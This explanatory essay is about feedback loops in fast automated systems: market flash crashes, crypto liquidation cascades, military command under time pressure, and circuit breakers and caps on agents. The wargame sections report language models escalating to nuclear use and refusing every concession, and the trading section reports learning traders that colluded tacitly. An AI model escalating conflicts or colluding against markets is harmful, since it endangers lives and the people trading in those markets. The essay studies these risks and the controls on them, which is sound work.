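Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, and found 18,520. They counted a move as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8%, and applied the reverse rule to upward spikes. The statistical pattern of the moves' sizes changed at durations of around a second, roughly the point below which people can't intervene. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a shift to a market in which only machines interact, with crowds of algorithms using similar strategies.

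The speed of an event shows that people did not steer it, but not that algorithms reacted to one another, because one large order can produce the same pattern by using up the waiting orders at ten successive prices. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed many such events to a type of order that lets a trader take the best offers on several exchanges at once without waiting for better prices to appear. A limit on size or price would be enough for a single order like this, but a chain of reactions between firms would need a safeguard that covers all of them. Price data alone are often not enough to distinguish the two cases, because they don't identify who placed each order.

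### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

In crypto markets, exchanges themselves run loops that force sales. Many traders use perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let them bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. A trader who puts up $10 for a $100 position would lose all of it after a 10% fall, so the exchange's margin engine automatically sells the position before then. That sale can lower the price enough to trigger a forced sale of another trader's position.

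On 10 October 2025, a post by President Trump threatening 100% tariffs on China set off the largest wave of liquidations on record. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* dates the start to 20:50 UTC. Over the next half hour, bitcoin's loss for the day reached about 10% and ether's about 13%, while market makers offered to trade less. CoinGecko reports that exchanges liquidated $3.21 billion of positions in one minute at 21:15. Liquidations over 24 hours exceeded $19 billion, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

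Three kinds of loop acted on one another. Margin engines sold into a falling market. Market makers withdrew, so each forced sale moved prices further. Price feeds supplied the prices that margin engines used to value traders' collateral, so falling prices led to more forced sales. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* adds that many exchanges pool all of a trader's positions and collateral in one account. This saves money in calm markets because gains on some positions cover losses on others, but a collapse in the weakest asset can force the sale of healthy ones. Some traders could not add collateral or move money because exchange websites had frozen.

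The role of Binance's price feed for USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, is disputed. Traders could use USDe as collateral on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and its price there fell well below a dollar. The head of the rival exchange OKX blamed Binance's promotion of the token for turning a normal correction into a catastrophe. In Galaxy's timeline, USDe's fall began at 21:20 at the earliest, after the worst minute of liquidations, so it may have forced further sales but can't have started the cascade.

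Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated the branching ratio on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced sale. The branching ratio, n, is the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling causes. It is the product of two measurements: how far a dollar of forced selling moves the price, and how many dollars of forced selling a given fall in price causes.

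| Period (UTC) | Further sales forced by a 1% fall | Further price fall from those sales | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | $3 million | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 20:50–21:20 | $59 million | 0.20% | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $7 million | 0.14% | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | $0.1 million | 0.03% | 0.03 |

Even at its highest, the ratio was far below one, so a dollar of forced selling led to about $1.25 in total, including the original dollar. Most of the damage on Hyperliquid seems to have come from the size of the first shock, which hit many indebted traders at once. About 88% of the forced selling after 20:50 happened within 30 minutes. By the last period, a dollar of forced selling moved the price about 70 times as much as in the first half hour, but the cascade ended because few indebted traders still had positions to close.

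An outer loop, Hyperliquid's backstop fund, also weakened the feedback by taking over failing positions without selling them on the open market. It absorbed 63% of the forced selling. In the worst minute, it took $576 million of the $641 million in forced selling, so only about a tenth reached the market and could lower the price.

The estimate probably misses part of the feedback. A forced sale on Hyperliquid could lower prices on Binance, cause liquidations there and push prices on Hyperliquid down further. Garcia Seuma's figures cover only feedback within one exchange, and he notes that the whole system could have amplified the shock more. A second calculation in the paper divides the total forced selling on the market, $733 million, by the $644 million sold in the first half hour, which implies an n of 0.12. But that method counts any chain reaction within the first half hour as part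 of the initial shock.

Garcia Seuma also tested whether the branching formula could predict how severe a fall would become. The formula implies that falls that begin with a higher n should grow more, in proportion to 1/(1 − n), but across 157 observations they did not. Markets where each sale moved the price a lot tended to have fewer positions close to liquidation, so the two parts of n largely cancelled out. In *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which covers the same crash, Garcia Seuma looked for a warning sign in prices, the slower recovery from small disturbances that often precedes a tipping point. It appeared in bitcoin's price in only 4 of 39 versions of the test.

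When liquidations and backstops cannot cover losses, exchanges use auto-deleveraging as a last resort, closing other traders' profitable positions to make up the shortfall. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, describes 10 and 11 October as its largest use so far, when several exchanges invoked it at once after liquidations had exhausted their insurance funds. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that it closed $2.05 billion of positions on Hyperliquid during this episode, with a burst between 21:16 and 21:21.

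FTI Consulting considers auto-deleveraging one of the causes of the spiral, while Garcia Seuma argues that Hyperliquid's emergency mechanisms kept the branching ratio down. Both can be right. Auto-deleveraging closes two opposite positions against each other, so it puts no sale on the market and doesn't lower the price there. But if a trader owns one coin and has bet against another as protection, closing the profitable bet leaves the trader with only the losing position, which may be liquidated next. The safeguard then stabilises the exchange but passes risk to its customers, and possibly to other exchanges.

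### AI trading agents

Trading agents built on language models could raise or lower the branching ratio, depending on whether they follow other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than human participants did. If real agents behaved like this, a falling price would lead to fewer further sales. But explicit instructions to maximise profit could induce the models to herd when herding was the best strategy.

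In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira simulated a stock market of language-model agents. The agents reliably traded as value investors, trend followers or market makers when told to, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could make many agents act alike. If a firm told all its agents to sell after a 5% fall, it would create the same kind of feedback as a margin engine.

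Agents that make the same decisions at the same time can also be dangerous without raising the branching ratio, n. If each of 30 agents has a 2% chance of selling in response to a sale, n is 0.6 whether or not they act together. But if they always make the same decision, one sale in fifty sets off 30 more at once, which could overwhelm traders who can hold only a limited amount, like those in the flash crash.

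AI traders may also make markets more fragile without copying one another's sales. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders that learned by trial and error. The traders learned to avoid competing with one another, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. This raised their profits but made the market less liquid, so a given sale would move the price further. In a liquidation cascade, the branching ratio n is proportional to that price movement, so n would also be higher if the number of indebted traders stayed the same.

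All three studies used simulated markets or laboratory tasks, with no real money at risk and no margin engines like those of October 2025. They identify ways AI agents could change the feedback but don't measure n in a market where such agents trade.

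## Speed and delegated authority in military command

An exchange can halt trading for every firm that uses it. Two opposing armed forces have no shared outer loop that can stop them both, so restraint has to come from each side's own chain of command. Each level in the chain delegates the decisions it can't make in time. The table shows a typical division of authority in air defence, with times given to a rough order of magnitude.

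| Level | What it decides | What it delegates | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons | The conduct of the campaign | Minutes after a nuclear warning, otherwise days or weeks |
| Theatre command | Rules of engagement, areas to defend, safe corridors | Single engagements | Hours to days |
| Battalion | Which battery takes which target, when to hold fire | Self-defence, and decisions when contact fails | Seconds to minutes |
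| Battery crew | Whether to fire, or whether to veto | Tracking, classifying and aiming | Seconds to a minute |
| Fire-control computer | What a track is and, in automatic mode, whether to fire | Nothing | Fractions of a second to seconds |

A slower level of command governs a faster one mainly through rules of engagement, which state in advance who may fire at what, and when. A theatre commander can't review every shot, but a crew can apply the commander's rules within seconds. However, the rules cover only situations the commander foresaw.

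### Boyd's cycle in an organisation

The usual argument for shortening these times comes from John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means interpreting new information using experience, training and culture. In a duel between two pilots, the faster one changes the situation before the slower one finishes responding to it, so the slower pilot keeps acting on outdated information.

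A pilot does all four steps alone, but in an army different people do them at different paces. Suppose a battery halves its cycle from 60 seconds to 30, while its battalion still sends an updated air picture every five minutes. The battery now makes ten decisions per update instead of five, so it acts faster on the same information. Daniels, who doubts that the model scales beyond a single pilot, warns that an emphasis on speed can magnify the effect of bad observations on strategic decisions. A force can even cycle so quickly that its actions no longer respond to what the opponent is doing.

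White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that armed forces are now removing steps from the cycle. Software first merges observing and orienting by presenting a finished picture of the situation, and then forecasts the enemy's next move. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", a forecast that passes a preset confidence threshold triggers the action without a human decision. People exercise their authority beforehand, when they choose the threshold. White worries that this one-way step from prediction to action lacks the feedback that lets a loop correct itself.

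A reader replied to the essay with the objection that a merged picture is only better-sorted observation. Orienting also includes noticing that something expected is missing and being willing to discard one's own explanation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated and published a summary of its classified report. Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. It misclassified one of the friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as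 a ballistic missile.

The crew that fired at the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a returning bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). A working transponder would have answered an electronic query and identified the aircraft as friendly. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder and found that the crew, believing itself under attack, had followed the rules of engagement. By setting those rules, higher levels of command had in effect authorised the mistake in advance.

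The Board also found that the electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries received little information from other air-defence systems. Some had a weak link even to their own battalion. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That procedure suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but the same automatic rule can be dangerous when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles along with the nine real ones, and about four-fifths of its warnings would have been wrong. With 900 enemy missiles and the same number of sorties, only about 4% would have been wrong.

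An Army briefing recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But a crew with a minute to decide and little information besides Patriot's own classification is likely to repeat the software's errors. The briefing also advised the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units" and to set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. A connected battalion can compare data from several radars, and a safe area takes no time during an engagement because commanders have already agreed on it.

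Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, called for stricter rules of engagement in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He argued that the coalition controlled the sky, so any aircraft in it was almost certainly American or British. The theatre command knew this, and a rule could have let every battery use that knowledge without delaying decisions. However, it would also have increased the risk from real anti-radiation missiles.

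### The Vincennes and Petrov

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, according to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry attributed these errors largely to stress and to unconscious distortion of the data by people who already expected an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

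The captain told his superiors that he intended to fire on an approaching aircraft, which his crew had misidentified as an F-14, unless it turned away. They agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. They had received the crew's conclusion without the radar data behind it, so their review did not correct the error. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone. The commander of a nearby frigate, the Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but his assessment did not affect the decision.

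On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, stopped an error made by an automated system. A satellite system had reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. By his later account, he doubted the reports because the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the false reports.

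Petrov could compare the alarm with a second kind of sensor and with what he knew about nuclear strategy, but the Patriot crew had no comparable check. He also had several minutes, because a missile launched from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive. Most of the story comes from his own recollections. Nobody can know whether a different report from him would have led to a launch, since several more levels of command would have had to pass it on. If the attack had been real, his judgement would have reduced the Soviet leadership's warning time.

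President Kennedy, who formed the outermost decision loop in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, benefited from having time to decide. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that almost all of his advisers recommended conventional air strikes on Soviet positions, although they were unsure how many Soviet nuclear weapons had already reached Cuba. Soviet submarine commanders nearby had nuclear torpedoes. Kennedy took several days and chose a naval blockade instead. If he had been forced to decide within an hour, he might well have followed the majority.

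### Flash war and Richardson's model

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applied the idea of the 2010 flash crash to armed forces. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators had given markets. In a "flash war", one side's automated forces misread an event and respond, the other side's respond in turn, and the fighting spreads before either government understands what is happening. White describes a version that begins with a faulty sensor or a signal an enemy has planted.

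CNAS (2021) adds that competition could push governments to hand over control even when they see the danger, and that such a war might be hard to end. Unintended escalation can also develop more slowly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions planners who rely on brittle recommendations, and shifts in how states perceive the balance of power.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, developed a model of arms races in the 1930s that gives a condition for such an exchange to run away. Let x and y be the levels of hostile activity on the two sides. Then

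dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The rates k and l describe how strongly each side reacts to the other, a and b describe how strongly each restrains itself, and g and h are standing grievances.

If we ignore grievances and hold y fixed, the first side settles at x = (k/a)y, where its reaction and restraint balance. The second side responds to that level and settles at y = (l/b)x. One full round of responses therefore multiplies hostility by kl/(ab). Hostility dies away if ab is greater than kl and grows exponentially if ab is smaller.

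With a and b at 1 and k and l at 0.8, each round multiplies hostility by 0.64. With k and l at 1.2, the factor is 1.44. If the rates are per hour and both sides start equally hostile, the equations give these results:

| Reaction (k and l) | Restraint (a and b) | What happens to hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | Halves every 3.5 hours |
| 1.2 | 1 | Doubles every 3.5 hours |
| 8 | 10 | Halves every 21 minutes |
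| 12 | 10 | Doubles every 21 minutes |
| 8 | 1 | Doubles every 6 minutes |

If automation makes both reaction and restraint ten times as fast, a crisis that would have settled still does, but sooner. The same crisis keeps escalating if automation speeds up only reaction while restraint still depends on people. Hostility would grow about 33-fold in the half hour it might take to reach and brief a head of state.

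One side can destabilize the exchange on its own. If it doubles its reaction rate from 0.8 to 1.6 and the other side changes nothing, kl rises from 0.64 to 1.28 and the exchange no longer settles. Below the boundary, faster reactions raise the level of hostility at which the two sides settle. If each side's grievance adds one unit of hostility per hour, restraint is 1, and both sides react at the same rate k, each settles at 1/(1 − k), which is five units when k is 0.8 and ten when it is 0.9. This formula has the same form as the one for the average size of a trading cascade.

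Richardson was modeling arms spending over years, and nobody has measured these rates for automated forces. In practice, restraint may strengthen sharply as the danger grows. A threat can also make the other side back down, which would make the reaction rate negative and the exchange stable. The flash-war argument therefore depends on whether automated forces respond to force with more force, and on whether anyone can automate restraint as well as reaction.

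### What wargames add

In 2020, the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report on a wargame that set China against the United States and its allies, all with highly automated forces. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding de-escalation signals, which would weaken the restraint terms in Richardson's model.

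In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China followed its AI's advice and blockaded one Japanese port with a single destroyer, a move that baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, then shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed submarine, causing the first loss of life, and China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

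In this account, misunderstanding and the low threshold for attacking unmanned targets contributed to escalation at least as much as speed did. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and put machines in the field. This was less escalatory because people had time to think and losing a machine created less pressure to retaliate. However, it left the initiative to China. A single game can't separate these causes, and other players might have behaved differently.

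Players also switched systems to higher levels of autonomy to show resolve. Such a threat is both credible and dangerous because it reduces the player's own ability to hold back.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a wargame in which each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at first, and they occasionally used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI, which published the team's policy brief, describes the escalation as difficult to predict.

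A short instruction can change this behaviour considerably. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated a simplified version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, asking the model to consider de-escalation before each move, cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation in each game, disappeared. The nations still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so it is unknown whether restraint made them less successful.

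In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention, which could differ from the action. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. None of the models ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions or forms of surrender.

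Payne also built in accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Over ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident is between 40% and 80%. A side moved to all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident turned into all-out war. Escalation made accidents more likely, and also more destructive, because an error of the same size does far more harm near the top of the ladder than near the bottom.

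Some of the games had deadlines, which limited the number of turns rather than thinking time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline. Its typical peak escalation also rose, from nuclear posturing to above the level of a strategic nuclear threat. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Each model also had sole command of its country, with nobody above it to object, so the games don't test nested command.

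In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players play through a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and enough territory won the game. Over a few runs, players left free to set their own goals and write their own moves still found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

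League and Dawson acknowledge that they did too few runs to show whether models escalate because of their training, their goals or the list of available moves. But the change they made is the important one for nested command, because the aggression appeared when the level above set a more aggressive goal, much as a false claim spread to every agent when it started with the orchestrator.

Models escalate less when they make single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Almost all of these choices were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

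Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of the games would have included it, less than half the 95% that Payne recorded. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and most of the models differ, but it suggests that the rules of the game and the two sides' reactions to each other caused much of the escalation.

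Inconsistent advice is a problem even without an opponent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions that Jensen and colleagues asked. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A commander who tests such a system once learns little about what it will recommend next time.

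Restraint can also invite aggression, which Richardson's model leaves out. GPT-5.2's opponents learned that they could escalate against it safely. In a simulated Taiwan conflict, the team playing China moved more aggressively against an AI-led US security council that aimed to minimise confrontation, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). The institute cautions that the China team consisted of Americans, who may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as they do.

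### The case for speed and preset rules

Some attacks leave too little time for a human decision. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile at 25 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives in 83 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second arrives in 28. If the crew needs 20 seconds to decide and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach its target, the ship can stop the first missile but not the second. If an automated system makes the decision in one second, the ship can stop both.

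Scharre accepts this argument in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, where he calls speed one of two compelling reasons to take people out of the decision. His existing examples are all defensive systems that intercept incoming rockets, missiles or mortar rounds under the supervision of a person who can stop the system. He also argues that people often respond better than machines to situations nobody prepared the machine for.

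Defence can be fast without speeding up escalation. Shooting down a missile prevents deaths that a government might feel bound to avenge, which gives slower levels of command more time to decide. In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched. Automatic attacks pose more danger, as do defensive systems that mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat.

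Secure nuclear forces reduce the need for speed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure it can retaliate can wait to confirm a warning, while one that fears losing its weapons in the first strike has a reason to automate its response.

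Preset rules can also slow a reaction. White proposes that commanders raise the required confidence to near-certainty in an unclear crisis and lower it for defence in a fast battle. When its confidence is low, the system should default to a defensive or passive posture. In Richardson's terms, such rules reduce k and l without a person having to act.

The confidence score is the weak point, because it depends on the conditions in which engineers calibrated it. Suppose they calibrated it on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, and the system reports that a track is 99% likely to be hostile. If there are actually 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, roughly the ratio in Iraq, the true probability is 2.4%. White also warns that an enemy could feed false signals to the sensors, and that models trained on past wars won't recognise something new.

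In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that risk rises when people disengage, not simply when a machine has more autonomy. They propose keeping autonomy adjustable and requiring human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, similar to an approval step for an AI agent's most dangerous actions. This would keep air defence fast while slowing the moves most likely to widen a war, but they do not test the proposal.

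### Moves towards automated command

Armed forces are automating the supply of information to commanders faster than they are automating the authority to start a war. White reports that in the United States, Project Maven's AI tools search large streams of intelligence and turn sensor data into targets faster than any analyst could. A headset overlays maps, drone images and target markers on soldiers' field of vision. Other software generates possible plans for a commander, each with a confidence level.

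Militaries have given machines the most authority to strike at the lowest levels of command. Aegis, the short-range Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome can all fire automatically at incoming threats. In Ukraine, small attack drones can finish an attack on their own when jamming cuts the link to their pilot, and software reassigns roles within drone swarms. A drone that loses its link also loses its outer loop, so it can then only follow what its operator set before launch.

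The US government and Anthropic now disagree about how much further this should go. The Department of War wants access to the most capable AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, without guardrails, according to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned against autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. But such a promise covers only the last step, and language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the leader. Annett and Giordano report that early AI tools for military intelligence have already narrowed the choices people perceive before any human review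 begins. For example, a president might choose from three options without ever learning which others a model had left out.

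## Automatic stops and limits on authority

When people can't act in time, designers can set limits in advance. An automatic stop interrupts an inner loop, acting as fast as the loop runs, once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A cap restricts the loop from the start, for example by limiting its spending or preventing it from deleting data. Stock exchanges have used automatic stops, which they call circuit breakers, since 1988, so most of the evidence on how well such stops work comes from markets.

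### What each limit changes

| Limit | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Intervention delay | An exchange pauses trading within seconds of a sharp fall |
| Cap on spending or holdings | Largest possible loss | A broker's system blocks orders above a $2 million position |
| Cap on rate | Harm per minute | An agent may make one call per second |
| Cap on follow-on work, such as a retry budget | Branching ratio | Retries may make up only 10% of calls |
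| Cap on subagents | Fan-out and nesting depth | Subagents may not create further subagents |
| Ban on irreversible actions | Chance of permanent harm | An agent may draft a payment but not send it |

A faster stop helps most when harm accelerates, but a cap on how much a system can do in total limits the loss even if nobody notices the fault. Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If its systems had enforced the account's $2 million limit, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000, although the limit would also have blocked legitimate trades in that account. The accounting agent ran up a $50,000 bill, but a cap of 100 calls would have stopped it at about $330.

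Even when each loop has a cap, losses can add up across loops. If 1,000 agents may each spend $100, one shared mistake can cost $100,000. Limiting how deeply agents can be nested counters this by limiting their number. Lowering OpenClaw's limit from five levels to two would cut the maximum number of subagents in a tree from 3,905 to 30.

### The US limit up-limit down rule

After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges introduced a stop for individual stocks, known as limit up-limit down. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how it works:

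1. Each stock has a reference price, which is its average trading price over the previous five minutes. The reference changes only if the new average differs by at least 1%.
2. Trades may take place only within a band around that price. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for large companies' stocks above $3, and 10% for most smaller ones. At a reference price of $25, a 5% band runs from $23.75 to $26.25.
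3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest offer to buy rises to the top, a 15-second "limit state" begins.
4. If nobody fills or withdraws the offer within those 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

The rule combines a cap with a stop. Because the band already blocks extreme prices, the exchange can safely wait 15 seconds to see whether a pause is needed. In 2025, there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, an average of 43 per trading day across some 10,800 securities. About 89% of limit states ended without a pause, so a rule that paused trading at once would have caused nine times as many interruptions.

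The band limits how fast a price can move, but not how far. A stock that falls steadily by 3% every five minutes loses 31% in an hour but stays inside a 5% band, because the reference price falls with it.

The Operating Committee concluded that the bands need no recalibration. Its members are the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, which run the rule. Its figures count how often the rule acted but don't measure how much harm it prevented. More direct evidence comes from an analysis by economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the rule permanent, reports that the economists found evidence that the rule reduced extraordinary short-lived price swings, but that the result depended on their method.

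The rule applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but exchanges are moving to 23-hour trading on weekdays (The National, *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week*, 2026). The New York Stock Exchange plans 20% price limits for its overnight session (EconoTimes, *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits*, 2026). That is four times the daytime limit for large stocks, so a faulty algorithm could move a price much further at night before reaching the limit.

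### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy led to heavy selling when US markets opened. Trading halted 1,278 times, about thirty times the daily average for 2025. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts affected 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks), an average of more than three halts each. No halts occurred in 80% of such products.

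One safeguard helped to set off another. Protections against a catastrophic sell-off had delayed the opening of many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Without current prices for these stocks, traders could not easily value the funds that held them, and the funds' prices fell rapidly to their limits. The delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time.

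The rule could also use a bad reference price. If a security had no trade in the opening auction, the reference was the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund is worth $40, but the only offers are to buy at $30 and sell at $41. The midpoint is $35.50, and a 5% band around it has an upper limit of $37.28, so the fund can't trade at $40. According to the SEC, the exchanges' analysis showed that most halts under the rule occurred in securities without an opening trade, and that the midpoint often gave a skewed reference. The exchanges changed this part of the rule in July 2016.

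Exchanges responded at different times and in different ways, which made the day worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). They later agreed on common procedures.

### Where to set a market-wide stop

Other circuit breakers halt the whole market when a share index falls too far below the previous day's close. US exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987 and have changed the thresholds several times, as the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts.

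| Introduced | Falls that halted trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19% at the time) | No halts |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (4.5% and about 7% by October) | Two halts on 27 October 1997, which the industry considered unnecessary |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | No halt in the flash crash of 2010, when the index fell about 9% |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Four halts at 7% in March 2020 |

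Stock market circuit breakers halted trading unnecessarily in 1997, and the thresholds adopted in 1998 failed to halt it during the 2010 flash crash. The 1997 halts happened partly because the exchanges had set the limits in points. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage, so the limits tightened without anyone changing them. A fixed cap on the number of actions an AI agent can take would tighten in the same way as its tasks grew longer.

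China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January. On 7 January, the first halt came 13 minutes after the opening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016). Selling intensified when trading resumed, and the index reached the 7% limit about a minute later.

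China's regulator suspended the stock market circuit breaker after four trading days. The regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts and investors told Fortune that the breaker's thresholds were too low and too close together.

### The magnet effect

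The prospect of a trading halt can encourage the selling that the halt is supposed to stop. Someone who needs to sell today may be unable to if trading halts, and that risk rises as the price approaches the threshold. If many traders sell early to avoid this, they push the price towards the halt, which researchers call the magnet effect.

Fear of a halt raises the branching ratio of a trading cascade. Suppose a 1% fall normally leads to sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, and those lead to further sales in the same proportion. The total fall is then 2%. If fear of a halt raises the follow-on fall from 0.5% to 0.8%, the total becomes 5%, enough to trigger China's first halt.

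Some of the evidence for a magnet effect comes from China. In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling there had intensified as the market approached the 7% limit, and recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that US prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold in March 2020, but warned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a halt. An ordinary cascade would also accelerate, and because only severe falls reach the threshold, looking at those alone makes acceleration more likely to appear.

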